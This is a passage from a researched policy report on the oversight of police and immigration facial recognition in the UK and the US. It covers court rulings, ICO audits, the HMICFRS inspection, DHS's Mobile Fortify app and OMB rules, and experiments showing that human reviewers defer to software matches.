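The court also found that South Wales Police had breached its duty under equality law by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not ban the technology, so forces could keep using it under more precise policies.

With the phone app, an officer still chooses whose face to check. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those South Wales officers selected in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny, which also took these figures from the Guardian. The gap is a good reason to ask what rule, if any, guides an officer's choice. It doesn't prove bias, because the people officers meet on patrol are not a cross-section of the population.

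### The challenge to London's policy

On 23 February 2024 a live facial recognition system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to declare the Metropolitan Police's policy unlawful. They argued that it left officers too much discretion, as the South Wales policy had.

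The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Under the policy, as the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes it, police may use live facial recognition in three situations only:

- at hotspots for crime or missing people
- to protect major events, critical national infrastructure and the like
- at a place where specific intelligence indicates that someone they are seeking is likely to be

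The policy also sets criteria for who may go on a watchlist and requires senior authorisation. Before every deployment, police must weigh its effect on people's rights, including whether it might deter lawful protest.

Much of the argument was about the term "operational experience", part of the policy's definition of a crime hotspot. The claimants said it let officers follow their instincts. The judges read it as the experience of the whole force, applied alongside crime data and intelligence reports. They also rejected the argument that the policy allowed cameras wherever there was a crowd, because the number of passers-by is not one of the criteria.

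The judges upheld the written policy but did not decide whether officers follow it. The force had adopted that policy in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. The judges refused to admit expert reports on the technology's geographical reach and effectiveness, because neither bore on whether the policy was lawful. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, said the court had been clear that "our use of Live Facial Recognition is lawful", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. That goes further than the ruling, because officers can still ignore a lawful policy.

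The claimants also chose narrow grounds. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty, although Bridges had won on that second ground. The judges said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) discusses the significant questions that the narrow grounds left unanswered. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*.

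By June the Metropolitan Police was preparing to use live facial recognition in the West End and Soho, two of London's busiest areas. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported that critics accused the force of "rushing ahead" without regulation.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published its first audit of police facial recognition in August 2025. It covered South Wales Police, which had lost the Bridges case five years earlier, and neighbouring Gwent Police. The audit gave "a high level of assurance" about the two forces' procedures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. Strengths included human oversight of live deployments and quick deletion of faces that matched nobody,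 but documentation and training needed work, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*.

Computer Weekly noted that the published summary gave only the priority level of each recommendation and whether it concerned live or retrospective use. The ICO had agreed the scope with the forces beforehand. The ICO (2025) cautioned that the result did not "give the green light to all police forces".

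When the ICO gave its assurance about retrospective searches in South Wales and Gwent, it did not know of a serious fault in the national system. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said it had learned only the week before of bias in the algorithm that forces across the UK used to search the Police National Database. Police chiefs had known since at least 2024, when they raised the match threshold because of the bias and then lowered it again. Keaney called it "disappointing" that the ICO had not been told, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

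The ICO then audited the Essex and Leicestershire forces. Essex Police had paused its use of live facial recognition before the auditors arrived, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Leicestershire Police was not using live facial recognition at the time, so the ICO audited only its retrospective searches.

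The ICO summarised its findings in *Facial recognition in law enforcement*, published on 18 August 2026. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that auditors had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO concluded that forces met the expected standards in some areas but that "compliance remains inconsistent overall". It said forces needed clearer senior oversight, staff who understood their own roles, and records showing where personal information came from and who received it. It also wanted forces to take the images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources, delete them on time, and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

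Some of the 107 recommendations concerned legal compliance and others best practice, so the total is not a count of breaches. A single recommendation might correct one missing document or a fault that affected thousands of searches. None of the areas listed for improvement concerns the evidence an investigator needs before an arrest, so a force could carry out every recommendation and still arrest people on a match alone.

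In November 2026 the ICO published its audit of the Metropolitan Police, with 29 recommendations, including three urgent ones on retrospective searches. The High Court had not considered these searches because Thompson and Carlo's claim concerned only live use.

The ICO can issue legally binding orders, called enforcement notices, as well as recommendations. In October 2026 it gave the Metropolitan Police an enforcement notice and a reprimand over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for reporting retail crime (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). On facial recognition, it has relied mainly on audits and persuasion.

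### The inspection of retrospective searches

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, looked at retrospective searches because the Home Office asked it to carry out an inspection, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory had confirmed that the national database's algorithm was biased, and the government had to explain why police could go on using it. In its summary of those tests, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office said police were confident that their training, processes and working practices protected the public from the bias, so its defence of the system depended on staff following the rules.

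The inspectors examined police forces and the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime, and published their report on 11 November 2026. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The number of searches is 15% higher than POST's figure for 2024, though the two counts may not cover the same systems.

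The inspectors wrote that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", or that they needed to make further enquiries before taking action. Intelligence here means a lead, which is also how American policies treat a match. Some investigators did not always make enough corroborative enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action".

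An investigator who has never learned that a match is only a lead needs training, though they may still corroborate matches out of ordinary caution. If an investigator knows the rule but skips the enquiries, a supervisor needs to check the case before an arrest. Both failures contradict the Home Office's assurance, which relied on the assumption that training and working practices were already protecting people.

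The findings do not include a rate. "Some investigators" could mean a handful or a large minority, and the share who didn't know the rule would not be enough to work out how many arrests lacked corroboration. Even a low rate could affect many people because there are so many searches. If police relied too heavily on one in 1,000 of the searches that returned a possible match, that would be more than 200 cases a year.

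Auditors also found that, earlier in the process, users had uploaded blurred probe images and images with several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm remained more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Poor images make the software less reliable, so the investigator's own enquiries matter more. When those enquiries are missing, people from ethnic minorities are at greater risk from a false match.

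Police had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. In 2012 the High Court ruled against the Metropolitan Police's practice of keeping custody pictures of people who were never convicted. In February 2023 Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated that the national database held "probably several million" images unlawfully. A later review by Brian Plastow, his Scottish counterpart, put the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to Computer Weekly. Anyone whose picture stays in the database can be falsely matched in an unrelated case.

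Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the findings "alarming" and said police were not logging their use of the technology, so people could become suspects without knowing why. If searches are missing from the logs, the 291,341 figure may be too low. Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton who has advised police on facial recognition, said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but investigators had taken the computer's suggestions at face value. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to responsible use and were pleased that the inspectors recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities".

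In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to run images through facial recognition before closing any case, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. More searches will produce more leads that investigators have to corroborate, and some investigators don't know about this requirement.

### Why live use scored better

The ICO found higher compliance in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This may be surprising, since live cameras scan everyone who passes and have drawn most of the protest.

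Scale is probably a large part of the explanation. Police carried out 463 live deployments between January 2024 and late September 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). About five a week across England and Wales is few enough for a senior officer to authorise each one, whereas police run about 800 retrospective searches a day.

Live deployments also involve fewer staff, who work under closer supervision. In London, a trained operator watches the feed and the policy sets out a chain of command. In a retrospective search, an operator checks the result and passes it to an investigator, who may work elsewhere and may never have had the operator's training. The inspectors' main finding concerned investigators, so a force that trains its operators well could still have the problem unless the warning reaches the person who makes the arrest. New York's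 police print a warning on every possible match report.

Live deployments are also more public than a detective uploading a picture at a desk, which nobody outside the force sees. The Metropolitan Police publishes records of its live deployments, including how many alerts were false, and campaigners can watch in person, as Carlo has done several times.

Mistakes also come to light faster with live cameras than with retrospective searches. Thompson could tell the officers on the spot that they had the wrong man, and his case reached the High Court within two years. A person wrongly matched in a database search may learn of it only on arrest, or never, if the investigator looks into them and takes it no further. Both major court cases concerned live cameras, so forces have had to tighten their policies on live use under legal pressure that has mostly not applied to retrospective searches.

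A live deployment is also easier to stop. When an evaluation found potential bias in Essex, the force paused its cameras, worked with the software supplier and revised its procedures, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the episode a "fiasco". Still, Essex stopped using its cameras while it looked into the problem, whereas police chiefs kept the higher threshold for the national database only briefly.

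None of the audits separates these causes. The ICO's choice of forces may also explain part of the gap, since Leicestershire contributed only retrospective results. The Metropolitan Police audit is useful here because the force relies heavily on both kinds, and there too the ICO made urgent recommendations about retrospective searches.

Live use is not uniformly good either. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometric data, has watched recent deployments and seen differences in practice between forces.

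### The planned statute and watchdog

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the government announced it would legislate, having consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a statute with specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

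According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the watchdog could in extreme cases take enforcement action leading to a court injunction that stops a force from using facial recognition. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and independent experts would have to test the software for bias by age, sex and race. A separate code would cover businesses such as shops.

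The British code would set standards for every force, and the watchdog would not have to wait for someone like Williams or Thompson to sue. By contrast, New York's inspector can only make recommendations, and Florida requires some departments to publish a policy but sets no standards for its content.

But an injunction against a whole force is a blunt remedy. A watchdog might seek one if a force refused to test its software, but would be unlikely to do so because some detectives had skipped their enquiries. For ordinary breaches, it would need lesser penalties or the power to make a force retrain its investigators and report back.

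The announcement also covers live cameras in more detail than retrospective searches. The law would make clear that police may use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which is nearly always true in central London. The Metropolitan Police's own rule for intelligence-based deployments is stricter because it requires specific information that the person is likely to be there. How much the statutory test limits police will depend largely on how the code defines it.

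The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Her department said fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. Nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supported the plan on the understanding that "a real police officer" would make the final decision. But the inspectors had found officers who deferred to the software, and experiments show human reviewers miss some wrong matches.

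Critics disagree about whether regulation is enough. Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, wants live facial recognition off the streets, and she urged residents to tell the government so in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026). Digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June setting out the "minimum, necessary" protections they wanted in the law, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). Gikay (2026), an academic who responded to the consultation, favoured regulation over a ban or moratorium, arguing that both live and retrospective searches have proved effective in catching suspects.

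In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plan but noted that the government had not said which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code, how it would define necessity and proportionality, or whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He expects those details when the Police Reform Bill goes before Parliament.

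The Home Office also promises a new algorithm for retrospective searches from 2027, which it says independent tests have shown to be highly accurate and free of bias. Better software should reduce the number of wrong leads, but investigators would still need guidance on what else to check before an arrest. The government's announcement does not mention a corroboration rule. If the code included one, it would also need to require investigators to record what other evidence they had before each arrest that followed a match. Otherwise the watchdog, like the inspector in Los Angeles, could count the completed forms but could not tell what had led to an arrest.

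## American immigration agents: rules that the agency can change itself

In September 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a directive limiting how its agencies could use face recognition. It removed the directive from its website in February 2025, and that May its immigration agents began scanning people's faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. A White House memorandum still sets conditions for the app, but the department itself judges whether it has met them.

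### Sixty thousand searches before training

The directive followed several years in which federal agencies ran face searches under few rules. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven law enforcement agencies in DHS and the Department of Justice that had used outside search services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven began using these services without requiring training. The six that had figures ran about 60,000 searches in total before they required it.

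Most of those searches broke no training rule because the agencies had none. The FBI's position was less clear because its officials told the bureau's ethics and privacy reviewers that certain staff had to be trained before using one service, but in practice the bureau only recommended training. Ten of the 196 staff who had used the service had completed facial recognition training.

GAO made ten recommendations, and the agencies have since carried out seven. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, now checks every year that staff with Clearview AI accounts have completed training. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) let its two outside services lapse and created a training course. The three remaining recommendations concern privacy. Two are for the Department of Justice,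 which had not carried them out by January 2026. In the third, GAO asked DHS to deal with outstanding privacy requirements for the services its agencies still use. Officials said in June 2025 that they were working on it.

### What the directive required

Directive 026-11 applied to the whole Department of Homeland Security. It required tests for bias, let US citizens opt out when the purpose was not law enforcement, and barred agents from taking enforcement action based only on a facial recognition match, according to ID Tech Wire's *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs* (2025). The opt-out could cover an identity check at an airport, but not a scan by an agent enforcing immigration law.

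The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* lists further limits. The department promised not to use the technology to target people for exercising their constitutional rights or to carry out "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring". It also set up a process for approving each use. The ban on relying on a match alone also covered civil enforcement, which under American law includes deportation.

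"Sole basis" is a weak test, as the St. Louis case showed. An agent who detained someone because of a match and because the person was at a workplace the agency was raiding could say there were two grounds.

### A rule that vanished without a repeal

The directive was still on the department's website on 14 February 2025 and disappeared shortly afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. DHS now labels the page "archived content". No public order appears to rescind or replace the directive.

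It could therefore still be in force, or an unpublished document could have revoked it. The best evidence that the department stopped applying it is a February 2026 report by WIRED, which reviewed internal records. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, WIRED reported that DHS had approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition.

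Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing whether the directive is still in force. An agent who detains someone on a match alone breaches the directive only while it is in force, so if the department has revoked it, there are no breaches to count, even if agents act exactly as they did before.

GAO's record of progress has a related weakness. In April 2024 DHS's chief privacy officer, its civil rights officer and others finished reviewing how the department's agencies met privacy requirements for facial recognition, and GAO marked its recommendation for that review as implemented. If WIRED is right, DHS dismantled its central system for such reviews within about a year. GAO still lists the recommendation as met, because the review took place.

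DHS did not need anyone's consent to take the directive down, but Detroit cannot weaken its directives before June 2028 without breaking a promise that a court can enforce. The White House was more open than DHS when it replaced its own AI rules in April 2025. It identified the rescinded memorandum in the new one, so anyone can work out which applied on a given day.

### How Mobile Fortify works

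The technology news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025, citing leaked emails in which ICE told deportation officers to use it on people they could not identify. An agent photographs a person's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP's matching service. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints, which CBP compares with records in IDENT, the government's largest biometric database. The app can also read identity documents.

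After a match, the agent sees the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* took these details from user manuals. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gave a much higher number of images for the databases behind the app. Both figures may be right, since a single search may not cover every image the department holds.

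According to a DHS privacy document for staff, ICE gives people no opportunity to decline a scan. The department keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they match nobody. 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App* reported that these include photographs of US citizens. The 2023 opt-out excluded law enforcement, so scanning a citizen against her will would not have breached it. Keeping photographs that matched nobody is harder to reconcile with the promise not to monitor people indiscriminately.

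By February 2026 ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times, WIRED reported. CBP launched a version called Mobile Identify for local police who help with immigration enforcement. After a scan, it displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Biometric Update reported in June 2026 that another app, probably Mobile Fortify itself, could reach more than 1,000 state and local agencies. It was not clear how those agencies would train officers or whether anyone could audit the searches.

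### A "definitive" result

American police policies generally call a facial recognition match an investigative lead. But ICE has called its app's results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The article describes a CBP official's testimony about a woman agents had detained in an immigration raid. The agents scanned her face with the app and got two different names, both wrong.

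The order of the checks makes such mistakes harder to catch. According to the privacy document, agents take fingerprints when the face search finds no match. A wrong match does not prompt that second check, although fingerprints would help most then. An agent could still take them or look at the person's documents, but would need a reason to doubt a result that the agency calls definitive.

WIRED reported that the app cannot verify who people are. It searches a very large gallery instead of checking a face against one claimed identity. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in a billion, and the person an agent scans is not in the gallery. Under the NIST formula given earlier, a search of 200 million images would return at least one stranger about 18% of the time, and a search of 1.2 billion about 70% of the time. The real figures could be far lower, because the formula does not fit every algorithm.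 DHS has published no error rate for the app that would show how often this happens.

There is also no count of wrong identifications. If 1% of the 100,000 uses had returned the wrong person, there would have been 1,000 errors, and the public would know of two of them.

### The White House conditions for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set out the rules that certainly apply to the app in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster, but it sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It excludes AI in national security systems, leaving the military to its own policies.

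FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists the practices. For a high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact
- monitor it for harm
- train the people who use it
- build in fail-safes
- give people a way to appeal
- collect feedback from users

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. OMB told them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that fell short.

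An agency that wants to use a system can itself decide to avoid some or all of this work in three ways. It can decide that a system which OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as one used in law enforcement, does not meet the definition. It can call the system a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration. Its chief AI officer can also waive a practice for the system, after finding in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations.

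The Federation of American Scientists describes the 2025 memorandum as more flexible and agency-driven than the Biden administration's version. The earlier version explicitly required agencies to assess whether a system worked less well for some demographic groups, and the 2025 text does not repeat that requirement. DHS lost the directive's bias tests at about the same time as this federal rule for agencies became weaker.

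A person whom the app misidentifies can't sue under the memorandum either, because OMB states in a footnote that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public.

### How DHS classed the app

DHS listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact in the AI inventory it published in January 2026, and so accepted that the app's output can be a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. This is hard to reconcile with treating a match as only a lead, although DHS did not admit that agents use a match as the sole basis for a decision.

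ICE's entry, *Mobile Fortify*, lists 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation. More than eight months later, ICE still marked the testing it should have done before deployment as "in-progress", along with the impact assessment, an independent review, monitoring, fail-safes and appeals. It mentioned no waiver. ICE said it had not tested the matching models itself because CBP owns them, and referred readers to CBP's entry.

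An update dated 12 June changed the answer on monitoring to say that ICE had established "sufficient" protocols, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The entry included no monitoring results. FedScoop reported that DHS posted its update in July, three months after the deadline, and had by then generally filled in the safeguards for its high-impact systems.

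ICE may have finished the work by April and published late, or it may have kept using a system that OMB had told it to discontinue. It is unclear which happened, because the published answers don't include the date ICE completed each practice. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, said there should be "pretty big questions" about what happened to such systems between April and July.

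DHS removed other systems from the high-impact category altogether. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department classed as high-impact and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then "determined not" to be. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts addresses for deportation officers. DHS's reason is that officers review the addresses before deciding what to do. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that this reasoning is fallacious because the output influences the people who review it.

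ICE had reported its licence plate reader as operational since September 2025, but in the updated inventory it moved the tool back to pilot status and deleted every entry about safeguards. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. Neither agency gave a reason.

GAO concluded in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information, but Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, accuse DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO was checking whether DHS had filled in the fields, so "in-progress" was an acceptable answer, even though it does not let a reader judge how well the app works or whom it has harmed.

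### The case for the app and the case against

DHS says agents in the field often have little information about the person in front of them and must consult several separate systems, and that a single scan with the app is faster. It says the app supports criminal investigations and the protection of victims as well as immigration enforcement. The argument has some force, because an agent who cannot check someone's identity may detain them until a colleague can, and an accurate search could let a person with legal status go within minutes.

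The department has been less willing to say how it limits the app. When 404 Media reported in October 2025 that agents were scanning people in public, DHS replied that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Agents use the app in front of the people they scan, so there is less reason for secrecy than there might be with an undercover technique.

In September 2025 nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using the app, warning that such technology is often inaccurate, particularly for people of colour, and threatens free speech. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, complained in a coalition letter that ICE had not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that facial recognition was integral to the immigration operation in Minnesota early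 in 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that agents made 4,000 arrests in that operation. Nobody has published how many of those arrests followed a scan, or how many of those scans were wrong.

DHS has, or could collect, evidence that could settle much of the disagreement. The department's case is much stronger if the app rarely returns the wrong person and agents check its results against documents. But a faster search makes matters worse if agents detain people despite their valid documents because the app calls up a different record.

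### Courts, inspectors and Congress

No court appears to have ruled on whether agents may use Mobile Fortify as they do. A related lawsuit in Maine, involving people who observe ICE operations, has produced court records on what happens to information after agents collect it. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that CBP can use ICE's records on individuals in border screening. A person could therefore face consequences at the border long after encountering ICE agents in the street.

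An audit by the department's inspector general, reported in early 2025, called for better governance of AI across DHS, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI, privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The inspector general also found 66 AI uses that the department had left out of its public inventory without a formal justification. In October 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) described an audit of face recognition at airports that found poor protection of passengers' data. None of this work tested how immigration agents use the phone app, and no inspector general's audit of that appears to be public.

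The senators who wrote in September 2025 sent a second letter that November after getting no reply, according to the *Mobile Fortify* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. ICE can ignore such letters, but Congress could restore the directive's limits through a statute, which DHS could not undo by itself. Congress does not appear to have passed one.

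## Whether a human check catches a wrong match

Police policies generally rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. An auditor can count the reviews that staff skipped, as New York's inspector did, but cannot tell from that count how many wrong matches those reviews would have stopped. Researchers have tested how well passport staff, trained examiners and volunteers catch wrong matches. Most reviewers let many through, and they are more likely to accept a wrong match when they know that the software or a colleague has already accepted it.

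### Doing the check and catching the error

Detroit police carried out every review their policy required before they showed Porcha Woodruff's photograph to a witness. All three people who signed off approved the wrong woman, but an auditor would still have recorded full compliance with the confirmation rule.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, three signatures on a form do not show that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

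Suppose 100 wrong candidates come up for review, staff skip the review for a third of them, and reviewers reject half of the rest. About 67 get through. If staff reviewed every candidate, the compliance rate would be 100%, but 50 would still get through.

### Passport staff and specialist examiners

The Australian Passport Office uses facial recognition to find people who apply for a passport when they already hold one under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested its staff on a close copy of that task. The software, an earlier version of the Cognitec product in Britain's national police database, searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most like an applicant's. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants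 had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the eight matched.

| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport staff who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50% without finding a single fraud. The passport staff checked about 60 such lists a day in their normal work but did no better than untrained people. Length of service made no difference. Scores among all the passport officers ranged from 20% to 85%.

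The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong people. They overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong matches is the more valuable skill for police, since a wrong match can put an innocent person in custody, while a missed one loses them a lead.

The figures do not transfer directly to police work. A third of the applicants were children and another third were adolescents or young adults, and students in a first experiment found those faces harder to match than older adults' faces. The two photographs of an adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But passport photographs are sharp and well posed, while police often search with a blurred still. Seven examiners are also too few for a precise estimate of how well examiners in general perform.

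Comparing a photograph with a living person is not much more reliable. In an experiment by White, Kemp and colleagues (*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, 2014), passport officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

### Why the closest lookalikes get through

In an older experiment that White and colleagues use as a comparison, people looked for a face among ten photographs and were wrong about 30% of the time. Researchers had chosen the non-matching faces by hand from a small collection. In the passport test, software had chosen them from more than a million faces, and untrained people were wrong more than half the time.

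Ageing explains part of the difference, but only for lists that contained an old photograph of the applicant. People made about as many errors when the applicant was absent, and White and colleagues attribute those errors to the quality of the lookalikes. The reviewer's job therefore gets harder as the gallery grows.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) adds that people and algorithms may make mistakes for similar reasons, because both rely on the features of the face. If two strangers have similar eyes, jaws and hairlines, the software gives them a high score and the reviewer sees a strong resemblance. The reviewer has only the same two photographs, so the wrong matches ranked highest are the hardest to spot.

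A detective who compares heights or checks an alibi uses information that the software did not have. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police wanted, and noticing that requires no skill at matching faces. The face-matching experiments are therefore evidence against relying on a second look at the photographs, but not against checking a match against other evidence.

### Automation bias

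Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion and check less carefully oneself. It can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an examiner explains away a differently shaped ear because the software reported a 93% match. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Howard and colleagues measured how much a displayed decision shifts people's judgment. They gave volunteers twelve difficult pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed one person or two. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no information about the correct answer. The results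 below are from the 343 volunteers who passed a screening test with celebrity faces.

| Label beside the faces | Judged two different people to be the same | Correctly recognised the same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The researchers separated two things that could explain this, sensitivity (how well a person can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones) and the criterion (how alike two faces must look before the person calls them a match). The labels shifted the criterion but had almost no effect on sensitivity. Volunteers who read "same person" evidently still looked at the faces, but they accepted a weaker resemblance. Urging reviewers to pay closer attention may therefore do little good.

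The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. Where a policy requires a second reviewer, a reviewer who knows which candidate a colleague chose can be swayed by that choice as much as by the software's.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) compared faces with and without masks and found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked. In Christopher Gatlin's case near St. Louis, a hood and surgical mask hid much of the attacker's face, so a reviewer would have had less of the face to compare and more reason to trust the software.

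Warnings do not reliably prevent the effect. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), the experiment that Howard and colleagues set out to replicate, participants who had been told to ignore the on-screen labels still followed them. New York prints a warning that a match is not probable cause, but this result is a reason to doubt that the warning does much to change how a detective sees the two faces.

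### Two experiments from 2025

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested whether people rely more on the software when they have less time to look at the faces. The 129 participants saw each of 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether they matched. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own.

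The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest gain when they had only two seconds to look. But they would have scored 92.3% by copying every answer, so they must have rejected many correct ones. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 31% to 45% of the starting level, depending on the viewing time. With so few errors to test, the researchers could not establish that having less time made the drop larger. Participants who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain.

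These participants had no special training and could not look at the faces again before giving a final answer, whereas a police examiner usually can. Everyone gave an answer before seeing the system's, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first helps. But some people who had first answered correctly switched to the system's wrong answer.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) came closer to a police search. The researchers showed 149 members of the public a probe image of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, they randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as looking most like the robber, but when they had to name the culprit, they chose the three almost equally often.

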